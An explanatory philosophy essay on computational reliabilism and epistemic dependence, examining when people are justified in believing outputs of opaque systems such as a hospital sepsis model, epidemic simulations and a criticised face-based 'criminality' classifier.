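# Computational reliabilism and epistemic dependence: when people should trust automated systems

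## What is the problem with believing a system nobody can follow?

Epistemology is the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and what makes a belief justified. Computers raise a new version of an old question in the field, which is whether a person may believe a result when nobody can follow how the machine reached it. Durán and Formanek (2018) proposed computational reliabilism for computer simulations in *Grounds for trust*. On this view, whether a person may believe the result depends on whether the machine is reliable. Older work on epistemic dependence began with people, particularly the layperson who believes an expert.

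Suppose a physician on a hospital ward at night sees a warning that a patient she looked at an hour ago is probably developing sepsis, a reaction to infection that can kill. The patient had seemed well enough. The warning comes from a program that combined dozens of entries in the patient's record, and nobody, including the people who built it, can trace how it did so. One real sepsis program, the Epic Sepsis Model, has run in hundreds of American hospitals, according to *When the Algorithm Speaks First* (Hanhart and Zohar, 2026), a paper on how clinicians should regard the output of algorithms. The physician has to decide what to do for the patient and whether to believe the warning. If she believes it, what makes her belief better than a guess?

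### Justification, and where it comes from

Suppose she believes the warning and the patient does have sepsis. Being right doesn't show that her belief is justified, since she could also have been right by tossing a coin. Epistemic justification is whatever makes a belief properly held rather than a lucky guess. In *What Is Justified Belief?*, Goldman (1979) imagines a man called Nelson who believes a very complicated mathematical theorem because of thoroughly confused reasoning. The theorem is necessarily true, but Nelson isn't justified in believing it. A justified belief can also be false, as when a careful physician weighs good evidence well and is still wrong about her patient.

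Philosophers disagree about where justification comes from. Internal justification consists of reasons the believer can give. A physician who thinks a patient has sepsis, for example, can point to the fever and the falling blood pressure. External justification depends on facts the believer may not know, such as how often the method behind her belief gets things right. Goldman supports the external view partly with the case of someone who had excellent evidence for a belief and still holds it, but has forgotten the evidence. The person can no longer defend the belief, but Goldman holds that it is still justified because it had a good origin and memory preserved it.

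The physician cannot give any reasons based on the program's inner workings. If justification has to be internal, meaning that her reasons must be available to her, they must come from somewhere else, such as the patient in front of her or what she knows of the program's past performance. If justification can be external, she might be justified without being able to show it, or even without knowing it.

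Goldman's own theory, process reliabilism, is external. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology*, several epistemologists came to see his 1979 paper as a turning point in the field. He begins by listing bad ways of forming beliefs (wishful thinking, guesswork, hasty generalisation), which often produce false beliefs, and good ones (perception, memory, sound reasoning), which mostly produce true beliefs. So he proposes that a belief is justified if the process that formed it tends to produce true beliefs. Justification comes in degrees. A hiker who thinks she saw a mountain goat has a better justified belief if the animal stood 30 yards off than if she glimpsed it across a valley. Goldman sets no exact threshold and does not require perfect reliability, so a justified belief can be false.

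Some of the complications in Goldman's paper also apply to computers. Good reasoning from false premises can yield false conclusions, so Goldman requires only that reasoning be *conditionally* reliable, meaning that enough of its outputs are true when its inputs are true. The person must also be justified in believing the inputs. A sepsis program given another patient's blood results would go wrong in this way even if the program had no fault. Goldman also denies that reliability is enough when the believer has evidence against the belief. In his example, Jones has accurate memories of being seven, but his parents, whom he has excellent reason to trust, tell him falsely that he had amnesia and that the memories are inventions. If Jones still believes the memories, his belief is unjustified even though his memory is good, because he had evidence that should have stopped him. A physician who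 believed her hospital program's warnings after reading a damning evaluation of the program would be in the same position, even if the evaluation later turned out to be mistaken.

The 1979 theory does not fit the ward in one respect. Goldman counts only processes inside the believer's own nervous system, a choice he makes "with some hesitation". A computer in the basement is not part of anyone's nervous system, so on his terms the process is the physician's habit of reading warnings and accepting them. Durán and Formanek treat the computer itself as the process, which is a bigger departure from Goldman than their similar wording suggests.

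An espresso machine makes the idea of reliability easier to picture, though the example has a tangled history. Linda Zagzebski used it in 2003 *against* reliabilism: if the espresso tastes good, who cares whether the machine that made it is reliable? Goldman and Olsson (2009), in *Reliabilism and the Value of Knowledge*, replied that it matters for the next cup. A good cup from a reliable machine makes another good cup tomorrow likely, provided that the machine is still there, and a good cup from a bad machine that got lucky does not. (Durán and Formanek quote this reply as if it came from the 1979 paper, which has no espresso machine in it.)

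Goldman and Olsson give a second example that is closer to the physician's problem. Two drivers are on their way to the Greek city of Larissa, each with a navigation system, and there are two forks in the road. Both systems give the right turn at the first fork, one because it is reliable and the other by chance. The drivers then hold the same true belief, and they can't tell from one correct turn which system they have. If the reliable system is right 95% of the time and the other 50%, those are also their chances of being right at the second fork. Goldman and Olsson were explaining why knowledge is worth more than a true belief, which is a different question from what justifies a belief. But the example also shows why the physician can learn so little from one correct warning about one patient. She needs to know how often the program is right over a long run of similar patients.

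### Opacity, and the sceptical argument

A program's working is hard to check when the program is opaque. For computer simulations, opacity roughly means that their workings are difficult to access (Beisbart, 2021). The philosopher Paul Humphreys (2009) gives an exact definition in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if she does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements at that time. An element is epistemically relevant, roughly, if it bears on whether the result deserves belief. The process is *essentially* opaque to her if her nature makes it impossible for her to know all of those elements.

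A system is opaque to someone, in the plain sense, if they are missing even one element of how it works. It can therefore be opaque to one person and not to another, and it can stop being opaque to someone after a training course. If a company keeps its sepsis formula secret, the formula is opaque to the physician but may be clear to the company's engineers. Essential opacity is more serious because no amount of disclosure or study would remove it.

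Durán and Formanek rework both definitions. They treat a computation as a kind of argument, with premises, steps and a conclusion, so the relevant elements become the steps of a justification. A person can fail to know these steps in two ways. She may have no *access* to them, because the machine generates and discards them faster than she can take them in. Or she may have access but be unable to *survey* them, that is, to check them all against some set of rules in a finite time. They borrow the idea of surveying from debates about mathematical proofs too long for anyone to read. Their final definition joins the two failures with an "and", which suggests that opacity requires both, but their discussion makes it fairly clear that either is enough.

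How much of a computation a person can survey depends on what she already knows. Durán and Formanek describe a programmer who understands her computer's circuits and writes a program in machine code that displays "hello world". The program's execution is not opaque to her because she can justify every step. But she could not check every step of a large computation. At one step per second, without sleep, she would need about 32 years to check a billion steps, which is a small job for a modern computer.

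How strictly should one read "impossible"? There is no logical contradiction in a human being who checks a billion steps before breakfast, so if logical possibility were the test, nothing would be essentially opaque. Durán and Formanek settle on a common-sense reading, in which the limits are those of human beings with finite time, space and mental capacity. On that reading, they agree with Humphreys that most processes in computational science are essentially opaque to people. A sceptical argument follows:

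1. A person is justified in believing the result of a computation only if she can survey every step of it.
2. Nobody can survey every step of an essentially opaque computation.
3. Most computations in science are essentially opaque to human beings.
4. So nobody is justified in believing the results of most computations in science.

The conclusion is hard to accept because it would rule out trusting the physician's sepsis warning, as well as climate models and epidemic forecasts. But the argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject a premise.

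One could dispute the claim that so many computations are opaque. Julian Newman, a critic whom Durán and Formanek discuss, thinks that opacity is a symptom of poor software engineering, and that a well-built program with a modular structure lets people find and correct its errors. Durán and Formanek answer that good engineering also produces opacity, because programmers deliberately hide low-level details from one another so that each can work on a manageable piece. They also cite John Symons and Jack Horner, who argue that testing every possible path through a piece of software would take longer than any human timescale allows. Newman's argument has some force for programs that people write by hand, but much less for neural networks, whose internal numbers come out of a training procedure and do not divide into parts that anybody designed. *Misplaced Trust and Distrust*, a paper on medical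 AI, describes clinical systems of this type as impossible for people to understand fully.

The remaining premise is the demand for surveying, which Durán and Formanek reject. There is good reason to doubt it. Nobody can survey what the visual system does between light striking the eye and the belief that there is a cup on the table, yet few people would conclude that the belief is unjustified. Durán and Formanek draw a comparison with mathematics. Nobody can check a claim about all the natural numbers one number at a time, so mathematicians rely on general methods such as induction, and the question becomes what warrants the method. The comparison is limited, because a proof by induction is usually short enough for a person to read line by line, and a program's record of past success is not a proof. But it does raise a better question, which is what the physician needs if she doesn't have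 to follow the computation.

### Believing, relying, trusting and deferring

Part of the difficulty is that "trusting the computer" can mean several things. *Belief* is taking something to be true, here that the patient has sepsis. *Reliance* is acting on the expectation that something will work. A physician can rely on a warning she doubts, ordering blood tests because they are inexpensive and untreated sepsis is dangerous. *Deference* is adopting a source's answer because the source gave it, in place of one's own judgement or ahead of it. A physician defers if she thought the patient was fine and changes her diagnosis because of the warning alone, but not if she had already diagnosed sepsis before seeing it.

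Philosophers disagree about what trust is. *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025), a survey of the philosophical debate, describes it as reliance plus an "extra factor", which different philosophers identify with responsibility, commitment or goodwill. The difference between trust and reliance shows when things go wrong. People who rely on a car are annoyed when it won't start, but it would be odd for them to feel betrayed or demand an apology. Both reactions make sense when a friend gives away a secret. The survey also distinguishes trust, an attitude, from trustworthiness, a property of the trusted party. People can therefore trust someone untrustworthy, as Zholia Alemi's patients very probably did during the more than 20 years she worked as a psychiatrist without any medical qualification.

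Hatherley (2020), in *Limits of trust in medical AI*, argues that people can rely on AI systems but not trust them, because the systems can be reliable but are not capable of trustworthiness. He worries that patients who have to rely on them may end up with less trust in their care. Ferrario, Loi and Viganò (2020), in *Trust does not need to be human*, reply that this conclusion depends on taking relations between humans as the model for trust. On their account, trusting a medical AI means relying on it with little monitoring or control of the things that make it trustworthy, which requires no goodwill from the machine. *Medical AI* (2024) also objects to Hatherley, arguing that at least one existing account of trust between agents implies that a medical AI can be trustworthy. Kerasidou, Kerasidou and colleagues, in *Before and beyond trust*, consider trust the wrong foundation for the public's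 relationship with this technology.

Much of this dispute is about the word "trust." Hatherley and his critics agree that people can rely on these systems, and whether the physician's belief about her patient is justified does not depend on whether a program can betray her. But Hanhart and Zohar point out a problem with the definition that Ferrario and colleagues give. If trusting a system means relaxing one's checks on it, then a course that teaches clinicians to trust an algorithm's output teaches them to stop checking it. Hanhart and Zohar would reserve "trust" for the developers, regulators and hospitals behind the system, who make commitments and can answer for them, and speak only of relying on the output. This usage is more useful because it separates two questions that are easy to confuse: whether the people behind a program did their work honestly, and whether its warning about this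 patient should be believed.

### Two answers and a worry

Computational reliabilism's answer to the sceptic is that the physician's belief is justified if the program is reliable, and that people can gather evidence of its reliability from outside it, such as tests and its record of use. The other answer starts from epistemic dependence, which means believing something because another party has reasons for it that you lack. The philosopher John Hardwig argued that such dependence is normal in human knowledge and can be entirely rational, as when a physician accepts a radiologist's reading of a scan. It is much less clear whether his argument also applies when the other party is a program and perhaps no human has the reasons.

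Both answers face the same practical problem. The physician has probably never tested the sepsis program or met anyone who did. She has only its *reputed accuracy* to go on, meaning how accurate people say or think it is, and that may differ from how accurate it is for her patient. The Epic Sepsis Model shows how large the gap can be. Its use in hundreds of hospitals would lead most newcomers to assume that it worked well. When Wong and colleagues tested it independently, in a study that Hanhart and Zohar cite, it scored 0.63 on a standard measure of how well a system tells two groups apart. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, it would rank the patient with sepsis higher about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. It missed 67% of the patients who had sepsis. A missed patient produces no warning, so a physician who relies on the model's reputation is most at risk of error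 when she sees no alert. The worry is that such a reputation leads people to defer to a system without adequate grounds, which they lack even when the system is right.

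## How does computational reliabilism justify belief in an output?

Durán and Formanek base computational reliabilism on Goldman's principle that if a person S believes a proposition p at a time t as a result of m, then S's belief in p at t is justified. In process reliabilism, m can be any reliable process and p any proposition, but Durán and Formanek restrict m to reliable computer simulations and p to propositions about their results. So if a scientist believes that the Arctic will warm because a reliable climate simulation shows it, her belief is justified, even though she hasn't checked the computation and never could.

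Goldman's 1979 paper states nearly the same principle as Durán and Formanek's formula but then amends it, partly because of cases like that of Jones and his childhood memories. Their formula makes no exception for someone with evidence against the output. Taken literally, it would justify even the physician who ignores a damning evaluation of a reliable program. Durán and Formanek probably don't intend this, since they introduce the formula as reliabilism "in its simplest form", but anyone who applies it has to add the exception.

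Durán has since extended the theory to algorithms of all kinds, including neural networks. In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) proposes that a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it. A reliable algorithm is one whose outputs are true most of the time. To achieve this, people must have specified, coded and maintained it using reliability indicators, which are the methods, measures, practices and expertise that count as evidence of reliability. The final text of the chapter (Durán, 2026) replaces "algorithm" with "algorithmic system" because Durán wants to assess the people and practices around the code as well as the code itself. He also uses "true" loosely to mean adequate for the purpose at hand, so a temperature forecast that is off by a tenth of a degree can still count as true.

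The newer definition is too strong because it uses "if and only if" where the 2018 formula uses only "if". Suppose an unreliable program warns the physician of sepsis and she then confirms it with a blood culture. Her belief in the output is surely justified, although no reliable algorithm produced that output. The definition works better as an account of when the output *by itself* justifies a belief.

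The other difficulty is the role of the indicators. Suppose a careless team writes a sepsis program that happens to be right nearly every time. Its accuracy should make it reliable, but the definition also requires good practice, which the team did not follow. Durán writes that indicators either have a property that confers reliability or serve as means of conferring it, and he does not take a firm position on which. It seems best to treat good practice as a cause of reliability and as evidence for it, not as part of what reliability is. Otherwise, a program that is almost never wrong could count as unreliable, and it would be hard to see why anyone should care about reliability in that sense.

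### A tendency or a record

"Most of the time" can refer to how frequently a program's past outputs were true, or to its propensity, which is how often it would be right over a suitable range of cases, whether or not those cases ever come up. Durán and Formanek left the choice open in 2018, and *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) describes computational reliabilism as frequentist. Durán prefers propensities, siding with the philosopher William Alston, who defines reliability that way.

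Durán gives little argument for this beyond remarking that reliability is not merely a matter of track record, and he thinks the choice makes no difference to his chapter. But there are good reasons for it. A new program has no record, but it could still be reliable. A record can also come from the wrong cases. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) discusses the European rocket Ariane 5, which broke up about 37 seconds after launch. Its guidance software, which engineers had reused from Ariane 4, failed to convert a 64-bit number for the rocket's horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer because the number was too big. The same software had worked on Ariane 4 and in all the tests for Ariane 5, so it had an excellent record even though its propensity to work on a flight like that one had been very low from the start.

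The drawback is that nobody can observe a propensity. People have to use the program's past outputs as evidence of what it would do in other cases. Durán blurs the distinction between the propensity and the evidence for it when he writes that if failures continue over time, the propensity shifts and the algorithm becomes unreliable. If the program and the patients stay the same, further failures are evidence that the propensity was lower than people had thought, not that it has changed. It changes only if something else does, for example if the hospital starts admitting a different kind of patient. A program can therefore be unreliable for years before anyone has seen enough failures to prove it, and during those years its users' beliefs are unjustified without their knowing.

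### Reasons for the output, and reasons for trusting the system

Durán and Formanek avoid the sceptical argument by dropping the demand for surveying, but that alone doesn't explain why scientists put so much effort into testing their simulations and arguing about which tests are good. Durán and Formanek object that process reliabilism can't explain this effort, because on that theory a reliable process justifies a belief whether or not anyone has examined the process.

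So they bring back a requirement that Goldman dropped, called the JJ principle (the Js stand for "justified"). In their version, a method yields justified belief only if the method is itself justified. They apply this requirement to claims about reliability, not to belief in the output. A researcher can know something by relying on a reliable simulation, without any argument about the simulation, but a researcher who thinks that a procedure for checking the simulation is reliable has to give reasons. Similarly, the physician could be justified in believing that her patient has sepsis without having any view about the program, though she needs reasons if she tells a colleague that the program is reliable.

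The line between the two kinds of belief is not very sharp. One of Durán and Formanek's examples of a proposition about results is "the results are accurate for their intended use", which is very close to saying that the simulation is reliable. The formula requires no reasons for this belief beyond the fact of reliability, but the JJ principle does. The theory is more consistent if the formula covers only results about the world (the Arctic will warm, this patient has sepsis) and claims about how good the simulation is always need support.

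Each source of evidence for a system's reliability must itself be shown to be reliable. Durán and Formanek call this a "retrospective reliability chain". They give the example of Schelling's model of segregation, a simulation of how neighbourhoods divide into groups. It starts from a random arrangement of residents, which a separate program generates. If that program's numbers aren't really random, researchers can't trust the results, however good the rest of the simulation is. The same problem arises when people test a system. A hospital might check a sepsis program against the diagnoses in its old records, but the check is only as good as those diagnoses, which depended on laboratory tests that somebody had to calibrate.

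Durán and Formanek ask in a footnote where the chain of justification ends, and reply that they cannot answer the question there. This is a very old problem about justification in general. If every reason needs another reason, the reasons go on forever, go round in a circle, or stop somewhere without further support. Goldman can easily avoid the problem because, on his theory, a reliable process needs no further justification. Durán and Formanek gave up that solution when they brought back the JJ principle.

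The chain of reasons could still stop at processes such as simple arithmetic or reading a dial, which justify beliefs because they are in fact reliable. The theory would then need to explain why a person may stop at the dial but not at the simulation. A plausible explanation is that people have checked dials in many independent ways and rarely have serious doubts about them, but this is another reason, so it lengthens the chain. In his later work, Durán leans towards a different answer, describing beliefs as justified in relation to a network of connected scientific beliefs. In such a network, a laboratory test can support a diagnosis, and a long run of diagnoses can support the test. This avoids an endless chain, but beliefs can support one another and still be false.

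The regress doesn't bring back the original sceptical argument, which required someone to survey every step of a computation. Giving reasons for trusting a test is much less demanding. A hospital that follows a thousand patients to see which of them develop sepsis has a reason to trust or distrust its program, without anyone looking inside the program. The regress is a problem for every theory that requires reasons to be supported by further reasons, including theories about why the physician should believe a textbook. It does mean that computational reliabilism hasn't solved the general sceptical problem, as Durán and Formanek openly acknowledge.

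### Norman and Mr Truetemp

The JJ principle also bears on a famous objection to reliabilism, that a reliable process can't justify a belief if the believer has no idea the process is reliable. In *Externalist Theories of Empirical Knowledge*, Laurence BonJour (1980) imagined a man called Norman who is a completely reliable clairvoyant about certain subjects. Norman has no evidence for or against the possibility of clairvoyance or his having it. One day his clairvoyance leads him to believe, correctly, that the president is in New York City, and he has nothing else to go on. On the simple version of reliabilism, his belief is justified. BonJour thinks it is irrational, because from Norman's point of view it's an accident that the belief is true.

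In Keith Lehrer's version, from *Theory of Knowledge* (1990), a surgeon puts a tiny computerized device into the head of a Mr Truetemp without telling him. The device measures the temperature and gives him accurate thoughts about it. Truetemp finds himself thinking that it is 104 degrees, and he accepts the thought without checking a thermometer. He is right, as he always is about the temperature. Lehrer denies that Truetemp knows it is 104 degrees, because Truetemp has no idea why his thoughts about the temperature are correct.

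Truetemp is an especially awkward case for Durán's definition. Someone designed his device, and we can suppose they built and tested it so carefully that it satisfies every reliability indicator. Truetemp believes the output of a reliable system, so he is justified under the definition. Yet he knows no more about the source of his belief than Norman does, and he can't use the indicators because he has never heard of them.

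Reliabilists have several replies. In *Epistemology and Cognition* (1986), Goldman argued that Norman has evidence against his belief, if he thinks about it. If he were clairvoyant, he should have noticed by now that he kept forming beliefs in inexplicable ways and that they kept turning out true. He hasn't, so he ought to conclude that he probably has no such power. In *Epistemic Folkways and Scientific Epistemology* (1992), Goldman suggested that people judge a belief by comparing its source with a mental list of good and bad ones. Clairvoyance resembles the bad ones, so they call Norman unjustified. Jack Lyons restricts the theory in *Perception and Basic Beliefs* (2009). He holds that a belief can be justified without support from other beliefs only if it comes from a faculty that developed in the person through learning and inborn constraints, as vision does. This excludes a device that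 a surgeon recently implanted. A reliabilist can also accept that Norman and Truetemp are justified, and explain the contrary intuition as a judgement about how carelessly they behave.

These replies give little support to the view that a computer's reliability is enough by itself. Goldman's first reply suggests that the physician should also be suspicious if she has never heard of anyone testing the program, since a hospital that had tested it would probably have told her. His second explains why people judge as they do, but it's not obvious where an opaque program belongs on the list. Many people would put a thermometer on the good side, but they might not put an unfamiliar box with a number on it there. Lyons's restriction would exclude the program because hospital software isn't one of the physician's faculties. Her belief in its output would then need support from her other beliefs,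 which is roughly what the JJ principle requires.

The principle answers the objection only if the physician herself must have the reasons before she is justified in believing the warning. She would then differ from Norman, but the 2018 formula would be false, since a belief could result from a reliable simulation and still be unjustified. If she needs reasons only when she claims that the program is reliable, the formula can still be true, but the objection still applies, because a physician who makes no such claim can believe the warning as blindly as Norman holds his belief about the president. This second reading is closer to what Durán and Formanek wrote, since they say explicitly that the JJ principle is not required for the belief in the output. So their principle explains why scientists test simulations, but it doesn't explain what is wrong with a user who believes one without any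 idea whether it works.

Most real users aren't as ignorant as Norman or Truetemp. The physician knows that a program produced the warning and that her hospital chose to buy it. These facts give her some reason to believe the warning, but how good a reason depends on how carefully the hospital chose the program.

### Externalist or hybrid?

Durán calls his theory externalist, but he mostly means that the evidence comes from outside the *algorithm*. He contrasts it with transparency, which looks for justification in the algorithm's inner workings. When epistemologists call justification external, they mean external to the *believer*. A physician who has read a good trial of a sepsis program has evidence from outside the program, but her justification is internal in the epistemologist's sense because she can cite the trial. An engineer who can trace part of the program's code also has reasons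 he can give, and his come from inside the program. So even if all the evidence for a system's reliability came from outside it, this wouldn't make the theory externalist about justification.

Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, draw the same distinction and conclude that computational reliabilism is a hybrid. The system's actual reliability gives a belief external justification, as in Goldman's theory. They read the JJ principle as also requiring a responsible person to give explicit reasons for thinking the system reliable, which is internal justification. They defend the hybrid on practical grounds, because they take computational reliabilism to be a theory for people who have to decide which systems to trust, such as a police officer steering a robot through a suspected bomb laboratory. She can judge the robot's reliability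 only from her own evidence, so knowing just that her beliefs are justified if the robot is reliable wouldn't help her decide whether to believe it.

Durán's text supports both readings. His definition mentions nothing that the believer has to know, whereas his definition of justification through transparency requires the person to have reasons. In that respect the theory is plainly externalist. But a few lines later he writes that people have justification by *identifying* the methods, measures and expertise that make an algorithm reliable, and someone who has identified these can usually say what they are.

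Schmidt and Blatt are right about the theory as a guide to what people should do, and Durán's label fits the bare definition. The hybrid also allows the two kinds of justification to belong to different people, an advantage that they mention only in passing. The officer's commander may have good reasons to think that her beliefs about the laboratory come from a reliable process, even if she couldn't give those reasons herself. Then her beliefs are externally justified, and he has grounds to say so. This is more realistic than expecting every user to defend the system, though it leaves open whether the commander's reasons help justify the officer's beliefs if she doesn't know that he has them.

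### When is a belief that a system is trustworthy justified?

Ferrario (2024), in *Justifying Our Credences in the Trustworthiness of AI Systems*, gives a reliabilist account of the user's belief that a system deserves trust, whereas Durán's account concerns the user's belief in a particular output. Ferrario also thinks that people rarely just believe or disbelieve that a system is trustworthy. A physician may be very confident that a program won't crash, because it hasn't done so for months, and much less confident that it is accurate, because it recently mislabelled some scans. So Ferrario works with credences, which are degrees of confidence between 0 and 1.

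A credence can't be true or false, so he needs another standard of correctness for it. Adapting a theory by Weng Hong Tang, he calls a credence *vindicated* if it equals the objective probability of what it is about. For a sepsis program, this is the probability that a copy still works as it should at a given time. The designers decide in advance what counts as working by setting a minimum level for a combined measure of properties such as accuracy, safety and fairness. Suppose a company installs copies in many hospitals, and two years later each copy has an 80% chance of still meeting the standard. A physician who is 80% confident that her copy is trustworthy then has a vindicated credence.

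She might have arrived at 0.8 by a lucky guess, however, which would not justify her credence. Ferrario defines her credence as justified if and only if a reliable assessment process caused it. An assessment process is whatever she does to form an opinion of the system, such as comparing its answers with her own reading of the scans or looking for a certificate from an independent auditor. The process is reliable if a high proportion of the credences it produces are within some tolerance ε of the objective probability. With a tolerance of 0.1, a credence of 0.75 would be close enough in this example, but 0.95 would not.

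Ferrario also offers a formula for measuring how reliable an assessment process is, but it doesn't quite match his definition. In one version, each credence scores 1 minus its distance from the objective probability, and the average score is divided by 1 + ε, where ε is the tolerance. If three physicians have credences of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.95, and the probability is 0.8, their average score is about 0.92. With a tolerance of 0.1, two of the credences fall within it, and the formula gives 0.83. With a tolerance of 0.2, all three do, so the process should count as more reliable by the definition, but the formula gives 0.76. Researchers using the measure should fix the tolerance beforehand, or leave it out and report the average. They would also have to estimate the objective probability, which Ferrario accepts is generally unknown.

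Durán and Formanek ascribe reliability to the computation, whereas Ferrario ascribes it to the process by which a person judges the system. This seems right for the question he asks, since a program's excellence doesn't justify the confidence of someone who would have trusted a bad one just as much. But he doesn't require the person to know that her way of judging systems is reliable, and he acknowledges that his account shares the limitations of other externalist theories. A physician might be good at telling good programs from bad ones, yet never have checked whether her hunches turn out right and be unable to say what they rest on. On Ferrario's account, her confidence in the sepsis program is justified. But she is in much the same position as Norman, and Durán and Formanek would ask her for reasons.

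## What counts as evidence that a system is reliable?

The physician or someone at her hospital needs evidence that her sepsis program is reliable if she isn't to believe it blindly. For computer simulations, Durán and Formanek name four sources of evidence: verification and validation, robustness analysis, a history of successful and unsuccessful implementations, and expert knowledge. They rank verification and validation highest because these methods rest largely on mathematics. They call expert knowledge on its own rather weak, since experts can be idiosyncratic, but they offer no way to measure how much weaker it is than verification and validation.

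### Four sources of evidence for simulations

*Verification* checks whether a program correctly solves the equations its authors meant it to solve. Many scientific models describe quantities that change continuously, but a computer works in separate steps, so programmers replace the equations with an approximation. Verification looks for mistakes in that translation, in the data people enter and in the way they read the results. *Validation* checks whether the equations describe the world well enough for the purpose, usually by comparing results with measurements. A simulation could solve its equations perfectly and still predict the wrong number of infections because the equations leave out the spread of disease in schools. A neural network that predicts sepsis isn't built on equations describing the disease, so the evidence that it is reliable has to come mostly from validation.

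*Robustness analysis* helps when researchers can't tell from theory alone how good a model is. They build several models with different structures and check whether all of them give the same result. If they do, the result is less likely to come from a simplification in one of them. Michael Weisberg, whose account Durán and Formanek follow, requires changes to the structure of the models, so adjusting a few numerical settings isn't enough.

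Durán and Formanek take their example from Marco Ajelli and colleagues, who compared two models of an influenza-like epidemic in Italy. One simulated individual Italians and their contacts, using detailed population data and estimates of commuting between municipalities. The other, GLEaM, divided the map into cells a quarter of a degree across, linked each cell to its nearest airport, and assumed that people within a cell mix evenly, apart from differences by age. When started from the same conditions, the simulated epidemics peaked at nearly the same time, but the share of people infected was 5% to 10% larger in GLEaM. Ajelli and colleagues attribute this difference to the assumption of even mixing.

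Durán and Formanek conclude that the structure common to both models corresponds very well to the actual timing of the epidemic, but the comparison doesn't support so strong a claim. Two models can agree because they share a mistake. If the shared starting conditions were wrong, both simulated epidemics could peak in the same wrong week, and only data from a real epidemic could rule this out. The comparison does show which results depend on the mixing assumption, so a health ministry that doubted the assumption would have more reason to doubt the predicted number of infections than the predicted date of the peak.

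The *history of implementations* is the record of which techniques have worked. Programmers simulating a communications network might prototype it as a ring and as a star, then keep whichever performs better. Later programmers inherit the result. Failures are also informative. In his 2025 chapter, Durán cites the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave patients overdoses of radiation. Its makers had tested the software poorly, its error messages were cryptic, and the machine had no backup mechanism to stop a software fault from hurting someone. Durán and Formanek acknowledge that a good history can mislead when people move a technique to a new field. For example, engineers reused guidance software from the Ariane 4 rocket in the Ariane 5, and a fault in that software led to the loss of the new rocket on its first flight.

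*Expert knowledge* affects the other sources because experts choose the assumptions, decide which models are similar enough to compare and judge whether a result falls in a plausible range. Durán and Formanek interpret expertise broadly. A physicist who knows the theory behind a simulation but couldn't program it counts as an expert on the simulation, and so does a programmer who knows little of the theory. They add that expertise matters more than validation in climate science, where data for validation are scarce. But a shortage of data makes people depend more on experts' judgement without making that judgement more accurate.

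### Three types of indicator

When Durán extended the theory to machine learning, he regrouped the sources into three types of reliability indicator. *Technical performance* covers how people build, test and maintain an algorithm. It includes validation and the history of implementations, and adds matters specific to machine learning, such as how developers collect their data. *Computer-based scientific practice* covers the knowledge that developers build into the algorithm, including expert knowledge, theories, concepts and causal relations. The *social construction of reliability* covers how communities come to accept or reject an algorithm and its outputs, such as through debates and attempts to replicate results.

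Durán illustrates the idea with a microscope. People trust it because its makers used the laws of optics to build and calibrate it, because a trained user knows what she is looking at, and because other scientists can accept or reject what she reports. The social type is the main addition to the 2018 list, and what it covers has changed. Durán's earlier manuscript, *Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism*, lists scientific debate under both scientific practice and social construction, whereas the 2025 chapter lists it under the social type alone. This sorting matters mainly if the types play different roles, and Durán thinks they do, because he holds that good technical performance is necessary for justification but never sufficient.

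### The classifier of "criminal" faces

His main example is a program that sorts photographs of faces into "criminal" and "non-criminal". Wu and Zhang (2016), in *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions*, defend the program and reprint the paper that introduced it. They collected 1,856 identity photographs of Chinese men aged 18 to 55, with 1,126 photographs of non-criminals from the internet and 730 photographs from police sources. Of the police photographs, 330 showed wanted suspects, who had not necessarily been convicted. Wu and Zhang trained four kinds of classifier, and the best, a neural network, labelled 89.51% of the photographs correctly. Labelling every man a non-criminal would have been correct 61% of the time.

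Durán reports that the network classified faces correctly about 95% of the time. He takes this from another number in the paper, 0.9540, which is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the same measure on which the Epic Sepsis Model scored 0.63. The network gives each photograph a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which a score means "criminal". The ROC curve plots, for every possible threshold, the share of criminals the network catches against the share of non-criminals it wrongly flags. An AUC of 0.9540 means that the network would score the criminal higher in about 95% of pairs made up of one criminal and one non-criminal.

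Accuracy is the share of labels that are correct, and it depends on the threshold and on the mix of people in the sample. Suppose a program gave every criminal a score of 0.4 and every non-criminal a score of 0.3. It would rank them perfectly, so its AUC would be 1. But with the threshold at 0.5, it would label everyone a non-criminal, and its accuracy on these photographs would be 61%. Confusing AUC with accuracy doesn't undermine Durán's argument, because an accuracy of 89.51% is still high. But his definition of a reliable algorithm concerns how often its outputs are true, which AUC doesn't measure.

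Even the correct accuracy figure is weak evidence that a single accusation is right. Wu and Zhang made this point themselves to calm alarmed journalists. They assumed that 0.36% of Chinese men are criminals and that the program flags 89% of criminals and 7% of everyone else. Out of 100,000 men, it would then flag about 320 of the 360 criminals and about 6,975 of the 99,640 others. A flagged man would have only a 4.39% chance of being a criminal, even though the program would classify about 93% of all the men correctly.

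Durán has a different objection to systems of this kind, which he calls "just a bunch of data analysis". He argues that developers can manufacture high accuracy by choosing their data and settings carefully, and that accuracy isn't the same as scientific value, since Ptolemy's astronomy predicted well while misdescribing how the planets move. What counts as a crime depends on laws and social conditions, and the program uses no criminology, psychology or accepted theory linking a man's face to his conduct.

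In *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion*, Bowyer, King and colleagues (2020) found a more basic fault. All the criminals' photographs came from the police and all the non-criminals' from the web, so a program could use any consistent difference between the two sources to tell the groups apart, without learning anything about criminals. To show how easily this happens, they trained a simple classifier to separate a set of American mugshots from a set of ordinary photographs of faces, and it was right 95.86% of the time. They then ran it on 689 faces from a third collection, in which they expected almost nobody to have a conviction, and it labelled 63% of them criminal.

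Wu and Zhang had tried to rule out such explanations. In one test they assigned the labels at random, and accuracy fell to 48%, which they took as proof that the network wasn't merely memorising its training photographs. But any classifier would have scored about 50% on unseen photographs with random labels, whether it memorised or not. The test couldn't detect a difference between the sources either, because shuffling the labels broke their connection with the sources.

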